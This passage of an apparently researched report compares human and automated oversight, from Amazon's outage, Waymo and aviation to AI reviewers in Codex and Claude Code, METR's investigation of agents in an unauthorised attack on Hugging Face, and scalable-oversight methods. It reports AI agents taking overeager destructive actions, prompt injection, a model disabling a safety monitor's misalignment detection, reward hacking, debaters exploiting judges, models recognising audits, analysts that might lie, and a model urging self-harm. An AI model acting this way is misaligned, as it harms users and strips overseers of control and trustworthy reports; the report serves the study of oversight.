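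A safeguard on Amazon's support site, where customers report problems, also failed. Amazon had designed the site to skip an account check if the check returned no response. During the outage the check returned wrong responses instead, so the site locked out legitimate users. A developer could make the same mistake with an AI reviewer by arranging for a person to take over when the reviewer crashes but not when it confidently approves something it should reject.

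The outage is good evidence that people can repair failures that automation cannot, including one with no written procedure. To do so, the engineers needed to understand the system and have the authority to shut parts of it down. But Amazon's account covers a single outage and leaves out the many nights when the same software corrected faults unaided, and no team could update hundreds of thousands of records by hand. Amazon disabled the Planner and Enactors worldwide after the outage and planned to turn them back on once it had fixed the fault. It also planned to limit how much capacity the health checks could remove at once. A similar cap on how much an AI reviewer can block or approve in a given time would be sensible, because it would limit the damage before somebody notices an error.

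### Waymo's driverless cars

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. The company has automated the continuous supervision of the road, but its cars can refer ambiguous situations to remote staff for guidance. Its record, which is mixed, is the best available large-scale test of this arrangement.

In Waymo's own analyses, its driverless cars have had far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The result depends on how well the company matched its cars with human drivers on similar roads, but a poor match would not easily explain such a large difference. Removing the human driver seems to have made these trips much safer in ordinary driving.

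Such comparisons can provide a good deal of evidence about injuries but much less about the rarest and worst events. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each road death, so at that rate 100 million miles would lead to only one or two deaths on average. A fault that caused one serious accident every billion miles could go undetected for a long time.

Crash rates per mile barely reflect events that affect many cars at once. In December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo later explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Some cars stood in the road while they waited, which added to the congestion.

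This resembles the hypothetical review office where a filter suddenly escalates far more cases than the remaining staff can handle. The cars correctly detected unusual conditions and requested help, but too few staff were available to answer. Waymo responded mainly by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed with more confidence. That shortens the queue without adding staff, but it also means fewer human checks at dark junctions. This is an improvement only if the cars were nearly always right; otherwise it creates a new risk.

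In 2026, several Waymo cars drove into a stretch of California freeway that was closed for construction, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The state barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then suspended its driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries.

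A car that stops at a dark junction shows that it needs help, but one that drives into a closed road may not have recognised that anything was wrong, in which case more remote staff would have made no difference. Several cars made this same mistake. Human drivers make many more errors, but they make different errors from one another, and if one takes a wrong turn into roadworks, most of the drivers behind will not follow. Cars that share software can all make the same error, and so can thousands of copies of one AI reviewer.

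People outside Waymo contained both problems. Police officers were already blocking the freeway, and a regulator withdrew permission. During the blackout, other road users had to get around the stationary cars. Waymo's staffing figures would not include any of these people, although the safety of its service partly depended on them.

### Airline accidents fell as cockpits were automated

The history of airline safety is the strongest evidence in accident records against the worry about automation. *Forty-five years of airline safety analysis* looks back on the annual reviews that Learmount, a journalist, has compiled for Flight International since 1980. In 1985, the worst year, 2,230 people died in 41 fatal airline accidents. In 2025, 420 people died in 11. Airlines now carry roughly five times as many passengers, so the risk to each passenger has fallen by about 96%. Starting from the worst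 year exaggerates the improvement, but no plausible starting year would make it small.

Over the same decades, computers took over most of the flying. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026), which covers 1958 to 2025, groups airliners by generation. The newest generation, whose computers stop pilots from exceeding the aircraft's safe limits, has had fewer fatal accidents per flight than earlier generations. This comparison is more informative than the overall trend because old and new aircraft have flown in the same years under much the same rules. However, airlines with better training and maintenance may also be more likely to own the newer aircraft.

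Automation failures do not dominate the accidents that remain, either. In its review of 2025, FlightGlobal judged that almost all the accidents apart from the loss of an Air India jet had "traditional" causes, such as bad weather, bird strikes, poor maintenance and pilots who made mistakes or took avoidable risks. It blamed the collision of an airliner with a military helicopter near Washington on dangerous airspace design. *A comparison of automation and mechanical related accidents in air carrier operations* (2002) examined American accident reports from 1983 to 1999 and found that mechanical problems made a statistically significant contribution to the total (p = 0.042) but automation problems did not. The analysis used only about sixteen yearly figures, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

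These aviation figures probably can't be reconciled with the view that automation generally makes complex systems less safe. They are compatible with the narrower claim at issue, that automating oversight takes away what people need to handle surprises, because accidents can become rarer while pilots get worse at the tasks they seldom perform. The Boeing 747 pilots whom Casner and colleagues tested worked in one of the safest periods in the history of flying, but they had serious trouble navigating without their computer.

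Airlines also still keep two qualified pilots in the cockpit, who have the authority to switch the automation off and who train in simulators throughout their careers. The accident record therefore shows how automation performs alongside trained people who can take over. It includes almost no flights without them, so it can't show what would happen if airlines removed them. NASA's estimate of how often pilots manage malfunctions has the same limitation.

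Training and equipment also changed over the same period, so automation cannot account for all of the improvement. Airliners gained warning systems for high ground and nearby traffic, and engines became more reliable. In 2013 the Flight Deck Automation Working Group, which advised the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), made recommendations on equipment design, pilot training and the use of airspace. The committee that sent the group's report to the FAA expected it to lead to better guidance in all three areas.

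The overall number of accidents can also fall while a new kind of accident becomes more common. If accidents caused by confusing automation rose from one a year to two while all others fell from 40 to nine, the total would still fall from 41 to 11. Hörhager (2025), in *Aircraft automation and human performance*, analysed 496 incidents from NASA's confidential aviation reporting system and similarly found that pilots mostly regard automation favourably and accident rates are falling, but that in critical situations automation can add to pilots' mental workload and reduce their awareness of what is happening.

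Despite the good record, the FAA expects further automation to reduce some risks and introduce others, through highly complex systems and changes to pilots' tasks and qualifications (*Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation*, 2025). The Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) recommends faster modernisation, staffing and training in air traffic control because a system near its limits has less margin for surprises, which is almost exactly what Woods means by the risk of saturation.

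The aviation record gives AI developers good reason to combine automation with trained people who have the time and authority to intervene, but much less reason to replace those people. A company that cites aviation to justify its AI reviewers should be able to identify the people who can intervene and say when they last practised doing so.

### Failures that never become reports

Accident records are best at showing how a failure can happen. One documented case is enough to prove that a safeguard can shut down working machines, and engineers can then look for the same weakness elsewhere. Records can also support a comparison when the same fault occurs twice, as it did on the two Lion Air flights, but such pairs are rare and usually differ in more than one way. The first Lion Air crew, for example, had a third pilot in the cockpit, and nobody can say how much that mattered.

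Accident and incident records give little information about how often people or automation succeed. Holbrook and colleagues complain that airlines and designers base safety decisions on a small, unrepresentative sample of failures because they have almost no data on what people do when things go well. Incident reports contain even less about the routine successes of machines. A collection of reports will therefore tend to make both people and machines look worse than they are, and readers can't tell from it which it misrepresents more.

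Incident records also omit failures that nobody notices, which makes automation look safer. Pilots can report only the events they were aware of. If an AI reviewer approves a subtle act of sabotage and no one finds it, the developer's incident log will show an agent doing routine work. When recorded incidents fall after a company automates its reviews, the cause may be fewer failures or a loss of people in a position to notice them.

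AI developers could keep better records than airlines have, because software can record each action an agent takes and each verdict its reviewer gives. A developer can count the cases the reviewer settled alone, which the VOID study could not do, and can ask people to recheck a random sample. The sample has to be large. If people examine 1,000 approved actions and find none harmful, the developer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of all approved actions are harmful. If the reviewer approves a million actions a day, nearly 3,000 of them could still be harmful. The estimate also assumes that the people checking would recognise a harmful action when they saw it.

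## AI reviewers in use: approvals, code review and an incident investigation

Most of the automation in the accident records followed fixed rules. Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have used AI reviewers for work that takes judgement, such as deciding whether a command is safe or whether new code contains a serious bug. Both companies have published figures on how this works, mostly from their own staff and customers. They sell the products they describe, but few other organisations have comparable data.

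### How a request passes through Auto-review

Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit files in chosen folders and run commands on the user's machine, but cannot use the internet. If a task requires anything more, even fetching a harmless web page, the agent has to request permission. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for the feature, sets out what happens when an AI reviewer handles these requests:

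1. The agent submits the exact action it wants to take.
2. Codex sends the request to a second agent instead of the user.
3. The second agent reads a shortened record of the session, including the user's messages, the first agent's visible updates and the results of its earlier actions. It can look up missing facts but rarely does.
4. It approves or refuses the action and gives its reasons.
5. If it refuses, the first agent receives the reasons and an instruction not to seek the same result by another route. It has to find a much safer way or stop and ask the user.

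Codex interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row, or after ten in the last fifty reviews. The user can overrule a refusal, but only for one more attempt at that exact action. The reviewer then checks the request again, and can still refuse it if the policy does not let users override that kind of refusal. Some of the authority to intervene has therefore moved from the user to whoever writes the policy.

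OpenAI has a separate agent decide whether to approve requests to leave the sandbox, because the agent doing the task is trained to finish it, which creates pressure to treat restrictions as obstacles. The reviewer judges only these requests. Trębacz and colleagues warn that it does not protect against a model that hides its intentions, since such a model could make a harmful request look innocent or do its damage inside the sandbox.

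### One request in 240

In an illustrative snapshot of 720 requests, the reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue. The other three, or one request in 240, reached the user.

The seven refusals could mean that the reviewer catches dangerous commands that people let through, or that most of its refusals are false alarms. When OpenAI tested the reviewer on requests that its own employees had approved, it refused about 0.9% of them. At that rate it would refuse six or seven requests in 720, nearly the same as in the snapshot. Readers can't tell which explanation is right from the published figures, but a person who examined a few hundred refusals could.

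OpenAI also measured the reviewer's recall. It refused 90.3% of overeager actions, in which an agent goes further than the user wanted, for example by irreversibly deleting something. It refused 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or file hijack the agent. The 99.3% figure covers only attempts to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. Recall falls to 90.2% when the test also includes destructive deletions and data tampering, although Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the additional misses too minor to block.

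These test cases are synthetic, because OpenAI's real traffic contains too few dangerous actions to test on. Somebody had to think of each kind of danger to include it, so the results measure how well the reviewer handles foreseen dangers. The results may also be out of date, because OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before August 2026.

### Approval fatigue

The best argument for Auto-review is how people behaved without it. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's staff let Codex run any command beginning with "python", which allows it to do almost anything. One person's settings always allowed Codex to launch another copy of itself with the checks turned off.

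Anthropic found a similar pattern among its customers in June 2026. About 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission prompts, either entirely or for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts bypassed. Nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule to approve some commands automatically, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

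People who still saw the prompts became less careful as a session went on. Anthropic's 1,053 paid testers refused about 17% of the planted dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Testers who reached fifty prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start, which would explain part of the decline. The classifier's block rate stayed about the same however long the session lasted.

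The testers in the experiment also added little to the AI classifier. They blocked 143 dangerous commands, but the classifier had allowed only six of them, so using both would have raised the number blocked from the classifier's 937 to 943. The testers caught 13.6% of all the dangerous commands but only about 5% of the 116 that the classifier missed, which are the ones a second reviewer is there to catch. However, they were working on somebody else's project with nothing of their own at risk, and a programmer protecting a familiar database might do better.

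Willison, a software developer, commented on the results in August 2026. He agreed that constant approval requests do not make people behave safely, but pointed out that the classifier still let 11% of the commands through. How much that matters depends on how often agents attempt something dangerous and whether anyone else would notice.

### Auto mode in Claude Code

Anthropic's reviewer receives less information than OpenAI's. Anthropic explained in March 2026 that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its earlier actions. This stops the agent from persuading the classifier to approve an action, and keeps hostile text on a web page from reaching it. But the classifier also lacks context, so if the agent proposes to cancel a job with a certain number, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent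 looked the number up or invented it. When Anthropic tried including the omitted material, the classifier did worse at catching overeager actions.

Auto mode allows routine steps, such as reading files and editing the project's own code, without consulting the classifier. Other actions go through a fast filter that errs towards blocking, and anything it flags gets a slower second check. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. The second check reduced this to 0.4%, but it also raised the share of dangerous actions missed, from 6.6% to 17% on a set of 52 real overeager actions. Anthropic accepted the higher miss rate so that its users would be interrupted less often.

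With only 52 cases, the true share missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. These cases are still better evidence than synthetic ones, because they are actions that agents attempted during real work. But they came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or it was flagged afterwards, so the set leaves out overeager actions that went unnoticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but was wrong about what the user had agreed to. For example, a user told the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to shared code), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the code's change history. A colleague who knew the project would probably have checked first. Anthropic calls the move from careful manual approval to auto mode "arguably a regression", and recommends auto mode mainly to people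 who would otherwise turn the checks off.

Figures from real use in May and June 2026 are more favourable to auto mode. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode rather than being assigned one at random. Anthropic advises people to check high-stakes changes themselves, so the manual sessions may have involved riskier work.

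Auto mode has stopped some serious mistakes inside the company. In one long session, an agent tried to shut down processes across about two thousand parts of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran. A tired user might well have approved them, and a user who had turned off the prompts would not have seen them.

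### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

A user can supervise an agent by approving each action, or by letting it run and interrupting when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people move towards the second approach as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose from 5% of turns to about 9%. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops or the user interrupts it.

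Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each of the agent's steps to actively monitoring it. If that is right, experienced users keep some of the practice and current knowledge that adaptive capacity requires, and they give less attention to trivial requests. A low approval count would also be a poor measure of how much oversight people provide.

But people may be watching less closely than the interruption rate suggests. An agent that doesn't have to wait for approvals can do more in each turn, so interruptions per action may have fallen even as interruptions per turn rose. Many interruptions also had nothing to do with danger. In 32% of them people supplied missing technical context or corrections, in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% people had enough help already to carry on alone. The study did not measure how often people failed to interrupt when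 they should have.

The experienced users were also unusual. They had signed up after mid-September 2025, and the study appeared in February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have supervised differently from the start.

Claude Code also stops to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Woods wants machines to alert others when they are near their limits. Claude Code's questions are a modest example, though Anthropic cautions that it may not be stopping at the right moments. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where unforeseen problems seem more likely.

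### Automated code review

Code review happens later than approval, when the work is finished but before it is merged into a company's main code. OpenAI uses an AI reviewer on every proposed change inside the company, and by October 2025 the same system was reviewing more than 100,000 changes a day for outside users. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain that they deliberately accepted more missed problems in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that keeps raising false alarms.

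They express this as a calculation. Let *p* be the probability that a suspected bug is real, *S* the cost saved by finding it, *V* the cost of having a person check it, and *F* the further cost of a false alarm. The value of reporting the bug is then

*p* × *S* − *V* − (1 − *p*) × *F*

Suppose that checking a report takes an hour and a false alarm wastes another half hour. A bug that would waste two hours is worth reporting only if the reviewer is at least 60% sure of it, but one that would waste a hundred hours is worth reporting at 1.5%. This rule is sensible for familiar bugs but works less well for a new kind of failure, because nobody has a good estimate of *p* or *S*. The hospital staff and engineers in the field studies often caught trouble by following up a vague suspicion, and a reviewer tuned to avoid false alarms will leave many such suspicions out of its reports.

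Developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments led to a further change, compared with 53% of comments on code written by people. Trębacz and colleagues also report that fewer accepted changes needed bug fixes later. This suggests that the reviewer finds real problems, although a developer who changes the code may have accepted the comment without checking it.

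The reviewer and the agent that writes the code use the same underlying model. When the researchers reduced the computing power available for a review, recall fell faster on code written by Codex than on code written by people. This could be because the reviewer and Codex share blind spots, or because Codex makes subtler mistakes. The test cannot settle this, because it used only bugs that people had already confirmed and so could not reveal any that both the model and people had missed.

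In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) reported that OpenAI's engineers were starting to treat the AI reviewer's approval as proof that code was safe to deploy, and warned that people could lose their scepticism. The problem was not yet prominent, judging by how many bugs still got through.

In the same talk, Trębacz said she had several times thought an AI comment on her own code was wrong, and found only after about an hour of investigation that it was right. The AI had caught faults that an expert had missed in familiar code, but somebody with less time or knowledge would have had to accept or dismiss the comments without checking them. The experienced engineers OpenAI hired to grade the comments also found it hard to judge code they did not maintain.

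### Where the human work went

AI reviewers may create work as well as remove it, even at the companies that rely on them most. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that employees had taken on a different kind of work, called "meta-work", which includes building tools that make agents' activity visible, monitoring chains of agents and setting one agent to check another. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that this work grew from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive sessions with Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which relies on a Guardian article, indicates that the increase took about a year.

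By August 2026, agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee, and they spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, sees this as an example of Dekker and Woods's argument that automation changes people's work and doesn't just reduce it. He also relays an estimate of how long employees would need, at 250 words a minute, just to read what their agents write in a week.

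| Department | Hours to read a week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

An engineer who did nothing but read would get through less than a tenth of it. Nobody needs to read every word to supervise an agent well, but these engineers have to rely on some kind of filter. In Woods's terms, their attention is close to saturation on an ordinary day, so they have little spare capacity when something unusual happens.

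The agents make this worse by making urgent and trivial requests sound alike. One engineer compared them to children who use the same tone to say that a juice box needs opening and that they have cut a finger. Some employees have responded by building an agent that sorts the other agents' requests. That may save a good deal of attention, but people then depend on another filter, and somebody has to check whether it recognises urgent requests.

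The move to meta-work may preserve some adaptive capacity. Building a monitoring tool requires learning how agents fail, which is probably better preparation for a surprise than clicking "approve" hundreds of times. But the 22% measures how much of this work people do, not how well they oversee the agents. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, adds that engineers deleted or reversed code written by agents no more often than code written by people. That is reassuring about ordinary quality, although engineers did not adopt the agents at random and the comparison can't account for faults that nobody has found.

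Anthropic has also hired fewer beginners, with junior staff falling from 27% to 9% of new technical hires. Managers now look more for judgement and the ability to work independently. Hochstein objects that an industry that stops hiring junior engineers will eventually run out of senior ones. Bainbridge raised the same concern about plant operators in 1983. One company's hiring does not establish a trend. Anthropic can still recruit people who trained elsewhere, but this would not work if every company cut junior hiring.

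Bot Mutiny notes that outside researchers questioned the report's motives because Anthropic was expected to go public soon. A company about to go public benefits if investors believe its agents do most of the work. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed publishing measures of how well agents' actions are overseen, and announced plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Figures checked by those evaluators would be more useful here than the share of sessions spent on meta-work.

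### METR's AI analysts

Investigating failures seems the easiest part of oversight to leave to people, but it can involve too much material for them to read, even though they can usually take days over it and have only seconds to approve a command. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an unauthorised attack on another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour, and they found far more material than they could read.

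METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, describes the investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Three investigators, one of them a contractor from the AI safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and more than 70,000 messages and files. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, compares the transcripts to about 10,000 novels. Three people reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would have finished about twenty novels in six days.

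The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents often managed other agents, and the work used about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. The agents searched for patterns and selected a few excerpts for people to inspect.

The investigators tried to check this work by hand, but the excerpts were hard to understand without a lot of context. The analysts also wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often confusing and failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators had to accept much of the analysis without verifying it. One analyst left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

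The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. One described a malicious and deceptive act without making clear that it was either. The investigators had a second analyst review the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because the agent had "approval from the board", which was a message board used by the other participating agents. METR warns that its account may therefore be too charitable to the agents, or may make them seem more impressive and better coordinated than they were.

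METR also admits that it had no reliable protection against analysts that lied. GPT-5.6 Sol ran about 5% of the agents under investigation, so some analysts were reading about the conduct of copies of themselves. The investigators did not catch any analysts lying, but they were not confident that they would have. This is an extreme case of shared blind spots, because the reviewer might also share a motive with the agents it reviews.

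The human investigators had to improvise a good deal. The transcripts did not record the time of each action, so they devised a way to reconstruct the times and tested it against twenty exact times that OpenAI retrieved for them. To find out how much was missing, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that produced each one. They rewrote the analysts' instructions when the results were poor, and they asked nine OpenAI researchers what had happened and where the data came from.

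The investigators had planned to stay for two days, but returned twice after finding gaps in their evidence. Their first two visits relied on about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and for the third OpenAI provided a much fuller set of nearly 1,200. They learned only on that third visit that a word they had taken for the name of a project phase was the name of an agent. Researchers saw people act in similar ways in hospitals and software companies, where they doubted what they had been shown, changed their interpretation and found colleagues who knew more.

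Albergotti concludes that using AI to counter AI came up short. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood contractor, half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation". METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, but that a similar investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI. METR's two views are compatible because, without AI, three people could realistically have read only a fraction of one per cent of the transcripts.

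A larger human team could have read more, and a different model might have shared fewer blind spots with the agents. The investigators also relied on OpenAI, because they had no direct access to its data and had to request each new set. They could correct their early mistakes because OpenAI invited them back.

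## Proposals for AI-assisted oversight and the tests of AI reviewers

AI laboratories expect that people will increasingly have to supervise work they cannot judge without help, as METR's investigators did when they had AI agents do most of their reading. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight, though Google DeepMind calls it amplified oversight. The main proposals give people quite different roles.

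| Proposal | What the AI does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Critics and assistants | Points out possible flaws or gathers evidence | Judge every case, or the cases the AI is unsure about |
| Debate | Argues for both of two opposing answers | Decide which side is right, unless another model judges |
| Repeated audits | Helps test each new model for harmful aims | Find the cause, change the training and decide on release |
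| Trained oversight agents | Searches for situations in which a model misbehaves | Define the misbehaviour and decide how to respond |

If the fourth claim is right, the AI in these arrangements cannot do what a practised person did when something unforeseen happened. The tests so far provide a good deal of evidence about known kinds of failure but very little about unforeseen ones.

### Critics and assistants

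A critic is a model that reads another model's answer and lists its flaws for a human judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) recounts that early critics helped people find mistakes in summaries and computer code, but also reported some that weren't there. OpenAI's 2024 critic, CriticGPT, outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone.

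Google DeepMind's plan for advanced AI, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), aims for teams of a person and an AI that outperform either alone. It warns that a rater who receives a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, which could cancel the benefit of including a person. It also suggests collecting ratings from people and AI separately, then combining them.

Researchers at the company tried both approaches on 1,918 sentences written by its Gemini models, as Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) describe in *Human-AI Complementarity*. An AI fact-checker searched the web and rated each sentence up to 50 times. Its most common rating became its verdict, and the share of ratings that agreed with that verdict became its confidence. If its confidence was 62% or lower, the researchers used the majority verdict of several human raters instead.

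The AI alone judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, and people alone judged about 80.6% correctly. But people did better on the 280 sentences that the AI was unsure about (71.3% correct, against the AI's 60.5%), so combining their judgments raised accuracy to 89.3%. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when people could also see the search results and quotations the AI had found. Showing people the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence made them rely on it too much.

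This is one of the few demonstrations that people can improve on a machine more accurate than they are. However, people rated only 280 sentences, which contained about 111 of the AI's roughly 236 errors. The AI was confident about the other 125 or so, so no one checked them. An AI reviewer that escalates only the cases it is unsure about will have the same weakness.

The benefit also faded as raters gained practice. The evidence stopped improving their accuracy, and the kinds of help that steered them most strongly towards an answer began to make them less accurate. A company would therefore have to keep checking whether its AI assistant still helped.

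Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, with less encouraging results. Their 416 raters judged 3,957 items from safety-related tasks, such as recognising deception or an agent's dangerous plan. The researchers chose tasks that both people and models often get wrong. Committees of three unaided people were right 62.5% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 65.3%. The committees were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, so someone who always knew which to trust would have been right 78% of the time.

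Nobody found a good way to know whether to trust the person or the model. Shi and colleagues tried rules based on how confident each was, in 260 combinations of task, model and method. Even the best rule for each combination, chosen in hindsight, was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the better of the two alone.

AI assistance made people less useful as a check on the model. When raters saw three possible answers from Sonnet, with a reason for each, committees were right on 20.6% of the items that Sonnet got wrong, down from 36.7% without help. There was a similar fall when Gemini split the task into parts and filled in most of the answers. Overall accuracy changed little, because people also agreed with the model more often when it was right.

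This is a bad trade-off for oversight, since the main reason to add a person is to correct the model's mistakes. Committees recognised 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans without help, but only 81.2% and 84.9% with the two kinds of help. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons do not prove the assistance caused these changes.

### Debate

In debate, two copies of a capable model argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018, reasoning that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. In early experiments, debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, but otherwise it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

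*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on whether debate can correct people who start with a false belief. The experiments recruited 507 people to judge claims about unfamiliar science and technology, and about half of them began with a false belief about the subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued over the claim in three short turns each.

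People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. It did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, gave the best result, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Guessing between two answers would be right half the time, so individual judges went from somewhat worse than chance to somewhat better. That is a worthwhile gain for people who knew little about the subject, but a supervisor who is wrong 42% of the time is a poor safeguard. Judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 after reading a debate were right 75% of the time, but they were that confident in little more than a quarter of the judgements.

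Debate did not improve the accuracy of most of the weaker AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered the accuracy of Gemma, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be chance, but it was still right much more often than the human judges. The human judges were better at changing their minds, but the larger AI models needed to do so less often, so the experiment does not show that a developer should prefer human judges.

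Debate can also be used to train models, usually with an AI judge because training needs so many verdicts. Carro and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which debate training reduced reward hacking, where a model exploits the way a task is scored instead of doing the task. In another experiment they cite, training improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. A person who never sees the debates cannot notice that the debaters are exploiting the judge.

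The gap in ability between judge and debaters remains a problem. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes a 2025 comparison of four games in which a weaker system oversaw a stronger one. Debate worked best, but every method succeeded less often as the stronger system improved. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that the models work together to reduce their disagreement to simpler points that a weaker judge can verify, instead of trying to win. For example, a judge who cannot follow a long proof may still be able to check one disputed step.

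### Repeated audits

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay from 2025, starts from the view that nobody will soon be able to predict whether a training method will produce a misaligned model, meaning one with aims its developer did not intend. It recommends catching and correcting such models by trial and error, much as the bumpers in a bowling alley return a badly aimed ball to the lane:

1. Train the model, and audit it at several points with many largely independent methods. Some read its internal workings and others try to provoke bad behaviour.
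2. If a warning sign appears, look for the cause in the training data, the training logs and small experiments.
3. Return to an earlier stage of training, fix the cause and try again.
4. When the warning signs stop, release the model gradually and keep monitoring it.

AI can do much of the auditing, but under the essay's proposal, experts still judge whether a warning sign is serious and what caused it, and people regularly spot-check the model's work. These jobs require more practice and knowledge than approving commands.

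The essay's main worry about its own method is that repeated testing may select for models that evade the tests. A simple calculation shows how much depends on the training. Suppose each attempt produces a well-aligned model with probability *a*, and the audits pass all of these but also miss a share *m* of misaligned models. The probability that a model which passes is misaligned is then

(1 − *a*) × *m* / (*a* + (1 − *a*) × *m*)

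If the audits miss 5% of misaligned models and half of all attempts to train an aligned model succeed, about one passing model in 21 is misaligned. If only one attempt in a hundred succeeds, 83% of passing models are misaligned. A long run of failed attempts is therefore a reason to distrust the model that finally passes.

The essay recommends testing the audits by asking researchers who know all of them to build a misaligned model that passes. If the researchers succeed, the audits need work, but their failure would be only indirect evidence of safety because a model can be misaligned in so many ways. According to the essay, the whole approach will probably start to fail once models reason about AI safety much better than people do.

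Later work at Anthropic tested automated audits on models that sabotaged their work openly. In one audit, a model asked to repair a crashing safety monitor disabled all of the monitor's misalignment detection, as the transcript clearly showed. The researchers name the focus on overt sabotage as their main limitation. A good auditor should catch sabotage this open, but a model that quietly does slightly worse work is a harder test.

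Audits also have to look like real use, or a model may behave well only because it recognises a test. Anthropic had an AI judge compare audit transcripts with real Claude Code sessions and choose the more realistic one. The judge chose the audit 4.6% of the time. When the auditing agent could use real instructions, tools and code, the figure rose to 32.8%, still below the 50% or so expected if the judge could not tell them apart.

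### Agents trained to look for failure

Transluce, an AI research organisation, trains specialised agents to find when other models fail. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* (Schwettmann, 2025) bases this approach on a principle from Richard Cook, the physician who wrote "Being Bumpable", that "failure free operations require intimate contact with failure". Overseers should keep measuring how close a system is to its limits, as Woods's theory also recommends.

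Transluce's work begins with a description of a misbehaviour, such as flattering the user. A tool called Docent turns the description into detailed criteria, which human experts can check. An "investigator" agent then learns by trial and error to produce situations in which a model meets those criteria. One investigator posed as a depressed user, and the model it was testing, Qwen, told the user to carve a letter into their skin. Such failures are rare, which leaves the investigator little to learn from, so Transluce developed a way to reward it for getting closer to one.

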